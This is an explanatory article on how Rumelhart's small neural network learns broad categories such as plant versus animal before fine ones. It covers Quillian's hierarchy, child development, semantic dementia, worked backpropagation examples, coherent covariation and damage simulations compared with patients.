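# Progressive Differentiation: How Networks That Learn About Things Separate Broad Categories Before Fine Ones

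## Categories, networks and how a network learns

Progressive differentiation means learning broad distinctions between kinds of things before finer ones. The standard example is a small artificial neural network that the psychologist David Rumelhart devised in the late 1980s and trained on simple facts about eight living things: a pine, an oak, a rose, a daisy, a robin, a canary, a sunfish and a salmon. At the start of training, the network represents all eight similarly. Then its internal patterns for the plants become different from those for the animals. Later it separates the birds from the fish and the trees from the flowers, and it distinguishes the robin from the canary only near the end.

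According to *Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2003), Rumelhart meant his network as an alternative to models that store knowledge as explicit symbols. He was not trying to model children. James McClelland noticed that the network separated its eight items in an order resembling one that psychologists had already reported in children, and he thought the resemblance might be the beginning of a theory. Knowing how psychologists divide up categories and what the older theory of stored knowledge looked like helps explain why the resemblance struck him.

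### Three levels of category

A robin is a bird, and a bird is an animal. Psychologists distinguish a superordinate level (animal, furniture), a basic level (bird, chair) and a subordinate level (robin, kitchen chair). Researchers who study infants often call the broadest level "global".

Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) named the middle level "basic" in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*. They asked 200 students to list the attributes of named objects, with twenty students per name, and counted an attribute only if at least six of the twenty listed it. Furniture yielded three attributes. Tables, lamps and chairs yielded nine on average, and narrower kinds such as kitchen chairs only about ten, so most of the information is gained in the step from furniture to chair. Rosch and colleagues made the same point using cue validity, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given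 that it has a certain property. The total cue validity of a category's properties is highest at the basic level. It is lower for superordinate categories such as furniture, whose members have too little in common, and for narrower ones such as kitchen chairs, which share most of their properties with other chairs.

Among living things, the students treated "bird", "fish" and "tree" as the basic categories. Rosch and colleagues had expected "bird" to behave like "furniture" and "eagle" like "chair". But the students already agreed on eleven attributes for birds in general, and on fewer than fifteen for cardinals, eagles and sparrows. The researchers wondered whether a fish expert would have treated "trout" and "salmon" as basic, so the basic level may depend partly on what a person knows.

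### Quillian's hierarchy

In 1968 Ross Quillian, who was writing computer simulations of memory, proposed a way to store knowledge of this kind. Each category is a point in a tree, and links meaning "is a" run upwards from canary to bird to animal to living thing. The tree stores each fact at the highest category for which it is true. "Can grow" belongs to living thing, "can move" and "has skin" to animal, "can fly" and "has feathers" to bird, and "can sing" to canary. To find out whether a canary can move, the program checks canary, then bird, then animal, where it finds the answer.

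This saves storage, because one entry for skin covers every animal. It also lets someone who learns that a mahi-mahi is a fish add one link and infer that everything true of fish in general is true of the mahi-mahi.

If climbing the tree takes time, people should be slower to confirm properties stored higher up. In 1969 Quillian and the psychologist Allan Collins found that people did take longer to confirm that a canary has skin than that a canary can sing. But Rogers and McClelland review later experiments in which the predicted difference could disappear when experimenters controlled for how common a property is and how typical the animal is of its category. People also confirm that a chicken is an animal faster than they confirm that it is a bird, although "bird" is closer to "chicken" in the tree. Exceptions are another problem, because "has leaves" seems to be a fact about plants but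 doesn't fit the pine.

The most important gap here is that Quillian's proposal takes the tree as given and doesn't explain how a child would build it, or in what order.

### What children gain and patients lose

Two observations from the 1970s bear on that order. Keil (1979), in *Semantic and Conceptual Development*, studied which descriptions children think can meaningfully apply to which things. He asked children from kindergarten to sixth grade whether it was silly to say, for instance, that a rock could be an hour long or that a pig could be sorry. If a child accepted the same descriptions for two things, Keil put those things on the same branch of a tree. One kindergartner's tree had only three groups: a secret; a man and a pig; and a flower, a chair, milk and school recess. Recess was in the last group because the child accepted that it could be heavy. A sixth-grader's tree had separate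 places for a house, a flower, a pig and a man.

The trees clearly grow finer with age, but it is less clear how much this reveals about children's concepts. Keil compared different children at different ages, and his distinctions (events versus objects, living versus non-living things) are mostly much broader than bird versus fish. The results also depend on the method. Russell and Hallowell point out in *Up and Down the Ontological Tree* that young children's knowledge looks very primitive when they judge silly sentences, but well developed when they are tested on how they extend a new word. They add that the word tests used picture-matching, so children may have been matching by appearance.

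The other observation comes from patients who lose their knowledge. In 1975 Elizabeth Warrington, a neuropsychologist at the National Hospital in London, described three patients who were losing their knowledge of facts while much else in their minds remained intact. Neurologists now call the condition semantic dementia. In an interview in *Today's Neuroscience, Tomorrow's History*, Warrington recalled meeting her first such patient during a routine test. She showed him a picture of a pig without a tail, and he told her that the dog had no tail. When she queried this, he apologised and said it was the cat. Yet he remembered perfectly well what he had done the day before. She explained that an amnesic patient can say what a daffodil is but not whether he has ever grown one, while a patient like this one can't answer either question because he doesn't know what a daffodil is.

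Warrington was interested in the order of the loss. Her patients did better on "a canary has skin" than on "a canary can sing". Hodges, Graham and Patterson (1995), in *Charting the progression in semantic dementia*, saw the same order in one patient, J.L., whom they followed through several rounds of testing. He could still sort living things from man-made objects long after his finer sorting had declined. Shown a drawing of a swan, he answered "swan" in September 1991, "bird" six months later and "animal" a year after that.

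Warrington suggested that children learn Quillian's tree from the top down and that the disease destroys it from the bottom up. But the tree itself doesn't predict this order. "Can sing" is stored at canary and "has skin" is stored two steps away, yet patients lose "can sing" first. To explain this, Warrington had to assume that people enter the tree at the top. The order of loss also has exceptions. J.L. kept the words "dog", "cat" and "horse" after losing other animal names, and used them for other animals according to size. Common names in the middle of the tree can evidently survive better than their position would suggest.

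### Following one fact through a network

An artificial neural network consists of units and the connections between them, and contains no tree of categories. Each unit holds a number called its activation, and each connection has a strength called its weight, which may be positive or negative. Activation enters at the input units, passes through at least one layer of hidden units, and leaves at the output units. The training examples specify what the inputs and outputs should be, but the network has to learn what the hidden units should do.

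A simple network might have an input unit for each item (canary, robin, salmon) and each relation ("can", "has", "is"), and an output unit for each property (fly, swim, feathers). Switching on "canary" and "can" represents the question of what a canary can do. The correct output is 1 for "fly" and 0 for "swim". Before training, the weights are small and random, so the output is poor.

Suppose two hidden units, A and B, have the starting weights in the table below (the numbers are invented). Unit A receives 0.2 from "canary" and 0.1 from "can", which add up to 0.3. It then passes the sum through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and gets 0.574. Unit B receives a total of −0.3, for which the same function gives 0.426. "Fly" then receives 0.574 × 0.4 from A and 0.426 × −0.2 from B, about 0.14 in all, and the logistic function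 turns that into 0.536. The target is 1, so the output is too low by 0.464.

| Connection | Weight before | Weight after one step |
|---|---|---|
| canary to A | 0.200 | 0.206 |
| can to A | 0.100 | 0.106 |
| canary to B | −0.100 | −0.103 |
| can to B | −0.200 | −0.203 |
| A to fly | 0.400 | 0.433 |
| B to fly | −0.200 | −0.175 |

A network learns by changing its weights to reduce the error, which is the sum of the squared differences between outputs and targets. This requires calculating how much a small increase in each weight would change the error. Backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986, does this for all the weights in one backward pass through the network.

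The calculation starts at the output. Multiplying the shortfall at "fly" by the slope of the logistic curve at that point gives an error signal of 0.464 × 0.249, or 0.115. The change to a weight leading into "fly" is the product of this signal, the activation of the unit the weight comes from, and a constant called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight from A rises by 0.5 × 0.115 × 0.574, or 0.033.

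Hidden units have no targets, so their error signals must come from the units they feed into. The signal at "fly" is multiplied by the weight of the connection from A (0.4) and by the steepness of A's curve (0.244), which gives A an error signal of 0.011. Unit B's connection to "fly" has a negative weight, so B's error signal is negative too, and the weights into B go down. In a full network, every output unit sends back a signal, and each hidden unit adds up the signals it receives.

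If the same question goes through the network again, the output for "fly" is 0.544 instead of 0.536. The increase is deliberately small. Rogers and McClelland use a small learning rate and train the network for many epochs (passes through all the training examples) because a large change made for one fact can wipe out others.

Much of the later argument depends on which weights this lesson changed. The weights leading out of "salmon" did not change, because that unit was off and connections from an inactive unit are not adjusted. But every item uses the weights from A and B to "fly", so the lesson about canaries also slightly raised the network's "fly" output for the salmon and the robin. The robin's lesson will push those shared weights the same way again, and the salmon's will push them back. Over many epochs, the changes that items have in common add up, and much of the rest cancels out.

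### Why similar patterns lead to similar answers

After training, each item produces its own pattern of activity across the hidden units, which is the network's representation of that item. This representation is distributed, meaning that no single unit stands for the canary and every unit helps represent many items. Distributed patterns let a small number of units distinguish many items. Eight units that each stand for one thing can distinguish only eight things, but eight units that can each be on or off can form 256 patterns.

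They also generalise, because each unit adds up its weighted inputs. Suppose that three hidden units feed "fly" with weights of 1, 3 and −4, and that the canary's pattern is 0.9, 0.8, 0.2. The sum is 2.5, which gives "fly" an activation of 0.92. A robin with the pattern 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 gives a sum of 2.7 and an activation of 0.94. A salmon with the pattern 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 gives −2 and 0.12. Similar patterns give similar sums unless some weight is very large, so most of what the network has learned about the canary already applies to the robin.

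Hinton had applied this idea to memory in 1981. His network stored the fact that Clyde, an elephant, is gray. When he gave it another elephant, Elmer, with a pattern close to Clyde's, it filled in gray for Elmer too. It did this without classifying Elmer as an elephant and looking up what elephants are like, so it produced the same result as inheritance in Quillian's tree without using a tree. Hinton had to design those patterns by hand, but backpropagation later made this unnecessary. In 1986 he trained a network on the relationships within two families, and it learned useful patterns for the people by itself.

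Similarity can also cause errors. If the canary and the robin have nearly the same pattern, teaching the network that canaries sing will also push it towards answering that robins sing. To get both birds right, the network has to move their patterns apart or grow weights large enough to magnify the small difference between them. An untrained network has this problem with every pair of items, because its small random weights give them all nearly the same pattern. In progressive differentiation, the network separates the patterns of broad categories first, then those of finer ones.

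### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree about why learners distinguish plants from animals before they distinguish robins from canaries. Rogers and McClelland defend the parallel distributed processing (PDP) account, which holds that experience gradually adjusts the connection weights that store this knowledge, and that the order follows from how properties occur together in the world. Supporters of the "theory-theory" reply that people's informal causal theories hold concepts together. On this view, wings and hollow bones belong together because both help a bird to fly. Others hold that some of the structure must be innate. Carey (2011), in *Precis of the origin of concepts*, treats an innate stock of representations as the starting point for any account of conceptual development, but she also argues that learning can produce concepts that break with that stock.

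Whether children learn broad distinctions before fine ones is a separate question. Rosch and colleagues found that children sort and name things at the basic level first, which would mean that learning starts in the middle of the tree. Rogers and McClelland accept the finding about names but think that children make broad distinctions earlier, before they can talk. Rumelhart's network learned about eight items from a neat table of facts. Today's image classifiers and language models learn from enormous collections of photographs and text that nobody arranged into a hierarchy, and it takes experiments to find out whether they separate categories in the same order.

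## Rumelhart's network and the order in which it separates concepts

Rumelhart's network is a simplified descendant of two networks that Hinton built. The first was the 1981 memory that filled in the colour of Elmer the elephant. It stored three-part facts, such as "Clyde, colour, gray", using a bank of units for each part and a fourth bank that exchanged activity with the other three. When Hinton supplied the patterns for two parts, activity passed back and forth until it stopped changing and the pattern for the missing part had appeared. The answer depended on both supplied parts. "Colour" needs different completions for an elephant and a human being, and "Clyde" needs different completions for "colour" and "size".

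But because Hinton had designed the patterns himself, the model couldn't explain how anyone comes to represent elephants as alike in the first place.

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on family relationships and let backpropagation find the patterns. Given "Colin" and "father", for example, the network had to output "James". Each person had a single input unit, so nothing in the input showed who was related to whom. Hinton placed a layer of hidden units after the input units, where the network could form its own pattern for each person. After training, these patterns reflected each person's family and generation, and the network correctly inferred some relationships that Hinton had left out of the training examples.

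Rumelhart kept the main idea and removed some of the layers. He replaced the families with the living things in Quillian's tree, because he wanted to show that a network could hold everything in the tree and support the same inferences without any "is a" links. He presented the network in talks in the late 1980s, in a book chapter in 1990 and in an article with Peter Todd in 1993. McClelland connected the network with Keil's work on children, and later began using it with Timothy Rogers to study semantic dementia. Rogers and McClelland had hoped Rumelhart would join them, but he developed semantic dementia himself.

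### The network layer by layer

The version that Rogers and McClelland use has two groups of input units: an item unit for each of the eight plants and animals, and four relation units for "ISA" (is a), "is", "can" and "has". The item units feed a layer of eight representation units. The representation units and the relation units feed a larger hidden layer, which feeds 36 output units, one for each property.

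Each training example turns on one item and one relation. The network should then turn on every property that correctly completes the statement and turn off all the others. The table gives the correct answers for two items.

| Relation | Number of output units | Canary | Pine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISA | 15 | living thing, animal, bird, canary | living thing, plant, tree, pine |
| is | 6 | living, yellow | living, big, green |
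| can | 5 | grow, move, fly, sing | grow |
| has | 10 | skin, wings, feathers | roots, bark, branches |

For "canary can", four outputs have a target of 1 and the other 32 a target of 0. "Wings" is among the 32 because wings are something a canary has, not something it can do. The network therefore needs a different answer for each of the four relations an item can be paired with, and the hidden layer allows this by combining the item with the relation. In *Are theories necessary to constrain concepts?*, Rogers and McClelland (2000) looked at this layer in a larger network that learned about 21 plants and animals. The plants' hidden patterns were spread out when "is" was switched on, but practically the same when "can" was, since all that any plant can do is grow.

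The representation layer comes before this combining step and receives no input from the relation units. At any moment in training, the canary therefore has the same pattern there whichever relation is on. When Rogers and McClelland describe the network as separating its concepts, they mean that it separates the patterns in this layer.

Each item has its own input unit, so the pine's input is no more similar to the oak's than to the salmon's. If the network later represents the pine and the oak as similar and the salmon as different, it must have learned this from the properties it learned to produce for each item.

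Rogers and McClelland treat the input units as a crude stand-in for experience. The canary unit represents meeting a canary rather than hearing the word, and the relation unit represents the situation: hearing someone name the bird, seeing what it looks like, watching what it does, or noticing its parts. They admit that, with one unit for all roses, the network never has to learn that two roses are the same kind of thing.

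To see how much the grouping depended on individuals sharing an input unit, the researchers gave five cats and five dogs an input unit each and trained the network on them along with other plants and animals. The cats all had the same properties, and the network learned nearly identical representations for them. The dogs' representations were similar but easier to tell apart, because most of the dogs differed in some property. Lassie and Laddie, the two dogs with the same properties, had almost the same representation. So the network can group individuals that don't share an input unit. It still doesn't have to recognise a cat by sight, which is a large part of what an infant has to do.

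### What the training facts contain

The full training table has eight items and 36 properties, and 93 of its 288 entries are true. The table has no entry for the fact that birds are animals. It lists "is a bird" and "is an animal" as two separate facts about the canary. The hierarchy is present only in how much the items have in common. The canary differs from the robin on 5 of the 36 properties, from the salmon on 13 and from the oak on 18.

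Some properties cut across the hierarchy. The daisy, the canary and the sunfish are yellow, while the rose, the robin and the salmon are red. The pine is the only plant without leaves. All eight items share three properties (being a living thing, being living and being able to grow), so these can't help distinguish them.

Fifteen of the outputs are names, including "plant" and "animal", but the network could also learn its categories from the other 21 properties. The canary differs from the robin on 3 of these, from the salmon on 9 and from the oak on 12. Rogers and McClelland also trained a larger version of the network without any category names, and it still separated broad categories before narrower ones.

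### Teaching the network about a sparrow

Rumelhart tested whether his trained network could make the kind of inference about a new item that Quillian's tree allows. He added a sparrow and gave the network only the fact that it is a bird.

The network first needs a representation for the sparrow. The procedure that Rogers and McClelland describe starts with a neutral pattern on the representation units, switches on "ISA" and compares the output for "bird" with its target of 1. Backpropagation then computes how to change the pattern to bring the output closer to the target. Ordinary training uses the backpropagated error to change the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and only the sparrow's pattern changes. The procedure repeats this in small steps until the error stops shrinking.

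The resulting pattern was close to those of the robin and the canary. When Rumelhart then switched on the other relations, the network strongly activated the properties the two birds share, including wings, feathers and flying. It partly activated "red" and "sing", each true of only one of them. Quillian's tree would have given a definite answer about feathers but none about singing. Rogers and McClelland expect these partial activations to be weaker in a network trained on more birds.

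The same procedure can begin with other facts. If the only information about a new animal is that it has wings and flies, the network will produce a pattern close to those of the birds it was trained on, even without being given the word "bird".

### Watching the categories separate

The sparrow test concerns a trained network. To see how the network learned, Rogers and McClelland trained it from the beginning, stopping at intervals to record its representations.

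The learning rate was 0.1. The starting weights were drawn at random from a uniform distribution with mean zero and variance 0.9. Each output unit also received a constant input of −2, which keeps its activation at about 0.12 when it receives no other input. In every epoch the network went through all 32 combinations of item and relation in a new random order, and the weights changed after each one. Training lasted 3,500 epochs, or 112,000 weight updates. By then every output was within 0.1 of its target for every combination.

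At each stop, Rogers and McClelland switched on the eight item units one at a time and recorded the activity of the eight representation units. After 50 epochs, all the items had similar patterns, with most activations near 0.5. After 100 epochs, the animals' patterns resembled one another and differed clearly from the plants' patterns. After 150 epochs, the network had also separated the trees from the flowers and the birds from the fish. The patterns for the rose and the daisy were still similar but distinguishable.

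The main groups were therefore in place before the network had completed a twentieth of its training. Its answers took much longer to become accurate, and it took about 1,500 epochs for every correct property of every item to have an activation above 0.6. The answers improved in the same order as the representations. For the canary, the network learned "can move" first, then "has wings", and finally "can sing".

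### How to read the trees and the map

Rows of eight numbers are hard to compare by eye, so Rogers and McClelland used two methods to turn them into pictures. Both start from the Euclidean distance between two patterns, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in activation at each unit.

The first method, hierarchical clustering, draws a tree. It joins the two closest patterns into a group, then repeats this with the group in place of its two members until every pattern belongs to one tree. In the earlier "fly" example, the three-unit patterns for the canary (0.9, 0.8, 0.2) and the robin (0.8, 0.9, 0.2) are 0.14 apart, while the salmon (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) is 0.92 from the canary and 1.00 from the robin. The canary and the robin therefore join first, at a height of 0.14. If the method represents the pair by its average, the salmon joins at a height of 0.96.

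In such a tree, the height of a join matters, but the left-to-right order of the items doesn't. The method draws a tree for any set of patterns, even random ones. The tree for epoch 50 has branches, but the joins are so low that the groupings mean little. The tree for epoch 100 has a high join between all the plants and all the animals. Its finer branches are still unreliable, and the oak is grouped with the rose instead of the pine. The tree for epoch 150 has the same groups as Quillian's.

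The second method, multidimensional scaling, maps the whole process. Rogers and McClelland took the representations of the eight items at ten equally spaced points in the first 1,500 epochs, which gave them 80 patterns. They calculated the distance between every pair of patterns, then arranged 80 dots on a plane to preserve those distances as well as possible. A line through an item's ten dots shows how its representation moved during training. The axes have no meaning of their own, and reducing eight dimensions to two always distorts some of the distances.

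On the map, all eight lines start close together in the middle. They soon separate into a bundle of plants and a bundle of animals, then each bundle splits in two, and finally the individual items move apart. The lines for the canary and the salmon run together for some distance before they separate, although each could in principle have gone straight to its final position. Rogers and McClelland attribute this detour to how properties occur together across the items. Their 2000 work includes a similar map for the network with 21 items, in which the plants also separated from the animals before any finer groups formed.

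### Why the learning has to be slow

Rogers and McClelland were repeating a simulation that McClelland had published in 1995 with Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly. In the 1995 run, the groupings at epoch 25 were still random, with the oak next to the canary. By epoch 200 the network had separated plants from animals but still grouped the pine with the daisy, and by epoch 500 it had the full hierarchy. The later simulation, which used different starting weights and targets, followed the same order but with different timing. Because the timing differed between the runs and epochs can't be converted into months of a child's life, only the order can be compared with that in children.

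McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly were mainly interested in why the brain has two memory systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, can store a new experience at once, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes slowly. The three researchers used Rumelhart's network to show what would go wrong if the neocortex learned quickly.

The researchers took a trained network and taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. In one condition, they trained it only on the penguin facts. It learned them quickly, but it also began to treat the other animals, and to a lesser extent even the plants, as things that swim and don't fly. This slightly improved its answers about fish but badly damaged its answers about birds. In the other condition, they mixed the penguin facts in with all the old ones, which they called interleaved learning. The network took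 much longer to learn about the penguin, but its other answers suffered hardly any damage.

Both conditions used the same learning rate, so the damage came from training on one thing without the others. The items share most of the network's weights, and when training on the robin stops, nothing moves those weights back toward values that work for it. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly concluded that a system that learns the general structure of a domain needs small changes and a mixture of examples, and that the brain needs a separate system to remember new facts in the meantime. They called this the complementary learning systems theory. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) trace it back to the ideas of the neuroscientist David Marr.

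The patients that Rogers and McClelland cite fit this division. People with damage to the hippocampus keep their general knowledge but have great difficulty learning new facts quickly. In semantic dementia, the temporal neocortex wastes away, but patients can still store new information quickly. So Rogers and McClelland use Rumelhart's network as a model of the slow system only. It isn't meant to explain how a child who has just heard the word "sparrow" can remember it a minute later.

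## The case that shared patterns of properties set the order

Rumelhart's network needs many epochs because it learns slowly, but Rogers and McClelland attribute its early separation of plants from animals to coherent covariation, the tendency of sets of properties to occur together across items. In the training table, anything with wings also has feathers and can fly, and anything with roots lacks skin and can't move. These regularities determine the order of learning through the weights on either side of the representation layer.

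### Lessons that add up and lessons that cancel

At one point early in training, the four animals share one representation and the plants share another. Suppose the network's output at that point is 0.5 for both "can move" and "can fly" for every animal. The table shows the error (target minus output) in each animal's lesson.

| Lesson | Error on "can move" | Error on "can fly" |
|---|---|---|
| robin | +0.5 | +0.5 |
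| canary | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| sunfish | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| salmon | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | +2.0 | 0 |

Because the animals share a representation, all four lessons change the same forward weights. Every lesson raises the output for "can move", so it climbs towards 1. The bird lessons raise the output for "can fly" but the fish lessons lower it, so it stays near 0.5, the proportion of animals that fly, until the birds and the fish have different representations.

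This doesn't yet explain the first split, between plants and animals. When training begins, all eight items have nearly the same representation, so training on the plants cancels what training on the animals teaches about "can move", just as training on the fish later cancels what training on the birds teaches about "can fly". The split has to start in the weights from the item units to the representation layer. Each of these weights changes only when the network trains on one particular item, so training on other items can't reverse the change.

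Rogers and McClelland illustrate the start of training with the oak, the pine, the daisy and the salmon. The untrained network gives almost the same output for all four, so the errors for two items differ only on the properties that one has and the other lacks. The oak differs from the pine on 4 of the 36 properties, from the daisy on 10 and from the salmon on 17. Backpropagation therefore moves the representations of the oak and the pine in nearly the same direction, the daisy's in a fairly similar one, and the salmon's in a different one. Each change is small because the error signal passes back through small random weights, but the changes accumulate, and the representations of the plants gradually separate from those of the animals.

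By itself, this drift would separate the birds from the fish almost as quickly as the plants from the animals. The canary differs from the oak on only five more properties than it does from the salmon, which seems too small a gap to explain why the plants and animals separate so much earlier. Rogers and McClelland say that the drift is only part of the explanation.

### How a small lead becomes a large one

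As in the earlier "fly" example, backpropagation multiplies an error by the weight of the connection it passes back through. If a property's forward weights are still close to zero, its error has almost no effect on the representations, however large that error is.

Some invented numbers, which leave out the hidden layer between the representation layer and the outputs, show how strong this effect can be. If "can move" has reached 0.7 for the canary and its connection has a weight of 2, the signal it sends back (error × slope × weight) is 0.3 × 0.21 × 2 = 0.126. If "can fly" is still at 0.5, with a weight of 0.1, its error is larger, but its signal is only 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.0125. The canary's representation therefore changes much more in response to the fact that canaries move than to the fact that they fly.

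The process reinforces itself. A slight difference between the representations of plants and animals lets the forward weights begin to predict "can move" and "has roots". As these weights strengthen, they carry back more error, which drives the representations further apart and makes the properties easier to predict. Once the network predicts "can move" well, little error remains to separate plants and animals further. By then, weak error signals from flying, swimming, wings and gills have begun to separate the birds from the fish, and the same process repeats at this finer level.

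Rogers and McClelland checked this by recording how much error reached the canary's representation from different outputs throughout training. When the network began to activate "can move" correctly, the error signal from properties that distinguish animals from plants was much stronger than the signal from those that distinguish birds from fish or the canary from the robin.

The cycle also depends on the design of the network. If each combination of item and relation had its own hidden unit, training on the robin would not change the network's output for the canary, and the effect of a shared set of properties could not build up across items. Rogers and McClelland and their colleagues conclude that a learner can be sensitive to coherent covariation only if knowledge about all kinds of things passes through the same layer.

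Sharing a layer causes the network to make some errors only in the middle of training. In the version with 21 plants and animals, the output for "has leaves" was at first intermediate for every item. When the plants separated from the animals, the output rose for the pine as well, even though every training example about the pine's parts had a target of 0 for leaves. It fell only when the pine separated from the other plants. In another run, the dog appeared far more often than the other four-legged animals, and for a time the network labeled the goat a dog. Young children also use the word "dog" too broadly.

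### Why the network learns wings before yellow

Frequency might seem to explain the order more simply, because the network is trained more often on the broader properties. Four items can move, two can fly and one can sing.

Three items in the training table are yellow (the daisy, the canary and the sunfish), but only two have wings (the robin and the canary). If the amount of practice set the order, the network should learn that the canary is yellow before it learns that the canary has wings. Rogers and McClelland found that it learned about the wings first. The output for "is yellow" rose at about the same time as the output for "can sing", which is true only of the canary.

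This happens because, while the robin and the canary share a representation, their lessons about wings reinforce each other but their lessons about yellow cancel out. The daisy and the sunfish are also yellow, but what the network learns from them doesn't help much because their representations are far from the canary's. The network therefore can't master "is yellow" for the canary until it separates the canary from the robin. The property's greater frequency raised its activation slightly compared with other properties at that level, but the network didn't master it any sooner.

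This is one comparison in one small network, and three items against two is not a large difference in frequency. But the result goes against the frequency explanation, so frequency alone can't be setting the order. It still has some influence. In the run with the extra dogs, coherent covariation determined which animals the network confused, and the name it gave them depended on frequency.

The three most frequent properties, such as being able to grow, belong to all eight items. The network learns these fastest because training on one item never reverses what it learned about them from another. They contribute almost nothing to its categories, though, because their targets are the same for every item. Their errors therefore push all the representations in nearly the same direction, and disappear once the network has learned the answer. Rogers and McClelland suggest that infants could quickly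 learn in this way that unsupported objects fall and that objects don't vanish, without knowing it from birth, but the simulation shows only that such learning is possible.

### Sets of properties rather than pairs

Covariance makes "occurring together" exact for two properties. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Across the eight items, the covariance of "can move" and "has skin" is 0.25, that of "can move" and "has roots" is −0.25, and that of "has wings" and "has feathers" is 0.19. For "has wings" and "is yellow" it is only 0.03. "Can grow" never varies, so its covariance with every property is 0.

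Rogers and McClelland argue that a pair of properties has little effect on learning if the two covary only with each other. If the oak and the salmon shared two extra properties that nothing else had, those two would covary as strongly as wings and feathers do. But wings and feathers also go with flying and with the name "bird", and all of these occur only in things that move and have skin. The extra pair would have no such links to other properties. In *Semantics Without Categorization*, Rogers and McClelland add the same qualification about similarity, which is that items that share many properties will not end up with similar representations if those properties don't covary with many others.

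To find the larger sets, Rogers and McClelland calculated the eigenvectors of the table of covariances. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that keeps its direction when multiplied by the table. It can be thought of here as one number for each property, chosen so that the product of any two numbers is as close as possible to the covariance of those two properties. In the first eigenvector, "can move" has a large positive number and "has roots" a large negative one, so their product is large and negative, like their covariance. "Is yellow" and "can grow" have numbers near zero. The second eigenvector does the same for the covariance that the first leaves unexplained, and each later one does the same for what remains.

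The middle column below gives Rogers and McClelland's interpretation of each eigenvector. The last column gives the approximate share of the total variance in the properties that each eigenvector accounts for, based on a separate calculation on the training table.

| Eigenvector | What it separates | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | plants from animals | 43% |
| 2 | birds from fish | 20% |
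| 3 | trees from flowers | 19% |
| 4 | red items from yellow items | 9% |
| 5 | the pine from the oak | 4% |
| 6 | the rose from the daisy, the robin from the canary | under 3% |
| 7 | the salmon from the sunfish | under 3% |

The list ends at seven because eight items can differ from their average in only seven independent ways. Its order closely matches the order in which the network separates the items. The second and third shares are almost equal, and the network had separated both the birds from the fish and the trees from the flowers by epoch 150.

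Rogers and McClelland inferred the connection from the match between the two orders, which is suggestive but isn't a derivation. The eigenvectors don't specify how fast a weight will grow. Exact learning equations came later, for networks with simpler units.

If this explanation is right, the network first learns whichever distinction has the most coherent set of properties behind it, which in this table is plants against animals, and has no general bias toward broad categories. Toys and tools are also broad categories, but toys have little in common with one another, so Rogers and McClelland expect no strong pressure to separate toys from tools early. Renaming the output "has skin" to "has eyes", or to an arbitrary symbol, would also leave learning unchanged as long as the same items had the property.

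### Damaging the trained network

Rogers and McClelland then asked whether the same network would lose its knowledge in the order seen in semantic dementia. In Simulation 3.2, they added random noise to every weight between the trained network's item units and its representation layer. They tested the network, restored the original weights, and repeated this fifty times at each level of noise. The table shows the average activation of three of the canary's properties.

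| Noise | can sing | has wings | can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 3.0 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.58 |

As noise increases, the score for the most specific property falls first, and the score for the most general one falls least. The three levels are most distinct at a noise of 1.5. By 3.0, the score for wings has fallen almost as far as the score for singing, and only the score for "can move" remains clearly higher.

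Rogers and McClelland imitated picture naming by switching on an item and "ISA", then taking the most specific name with an activation above 0.7 as the network's answer. The undamaged network always gave the specific name. With damage, it began to give broader names or the name of a close relative, and eventually it often gave no name. It seldom called a plant by an animal's name or the reverse.

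Noise shifts an item's representation away from its proper place. The network has learned to answer "animal" for a large region of patterns that includes all four animals, but "salmon" only for a small region around the salmon's own pattern. It therefore takes a much larger shift to lose "animal" than to lose "salmon".

General names can withstand damage better than more specific names even when they start out less active. In the larger network described in *Semantics Without Categorization*, basic-level names such as "bird" were the most active before any damage. As noise increased, they declined faster than the general names, which overtook them.

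### How well the damage matches the patients

The patient J.L., whose answers went from "swan" to "bird" to "animal", also made the other kind of error that the network makes. He called an eagle a duck in September 1991, then a bird at the next two sessions, and finally a horse. His errors almost never crossed from animals to objects, though he once called a peacock a vehicle.

Drawings show the same loss without requiring the patient to find a word. *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations* (Anand, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) describes drawings by 19 patients who heard only the name of the thing to draw. Distinctive features tended to disappear and typical ones to take their place. Within a year, for example, one patient began drawing ducks with four legs. The order wasn't perfectly regular, since another patient's elephant had lost nearly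 everything except its trunk, a highly distinctive feature.

Anand and colleagues also found that patients keep their knowledge of familiar and typical things longer, and *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* lists familiarity, typicality and generality as three separate influences on the loss. Simulation 3.2 doesn't vary familiarity, since every item appears equally often in training. When J.L. calls an eagle a duck, it may be partly because ducks are more familiar to him, but the simulation can't show how much familiarity contributes.

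Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2004) made a more demanding comparison in *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory*. They built a second network in which a shared semantic layer connects what things look like with what people say about them. Its 48 objects imitated patterns in people's drawings and lists of properties. The researchers removed between 10% and 35% of its connections and compared its naming with that of 15 patients over 57 sessions. As the damage increased, both the network and the patients failed to answer more often. Wrong names from the right domain, such as one animal for another, first became more common and then less common. The model's explanation for the later fall is that a badly damaged network can no longer produce any specific name, even a wrong one.

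General knowledge may survive damage because it is general, or because things with similar representations share it. These explanations usually make the same prediction, but the researchers could separate them using fruits. People describe fruits differently from both animals and man-made objects, but in drawings fruits resemble simple objects. The network therefore represented fruits as more similar to tools and household objects than to animals. If similarity protects knowledge, a damaged network should be worse at classifying a fruit as living or man-made than at classifying it as a fruit.

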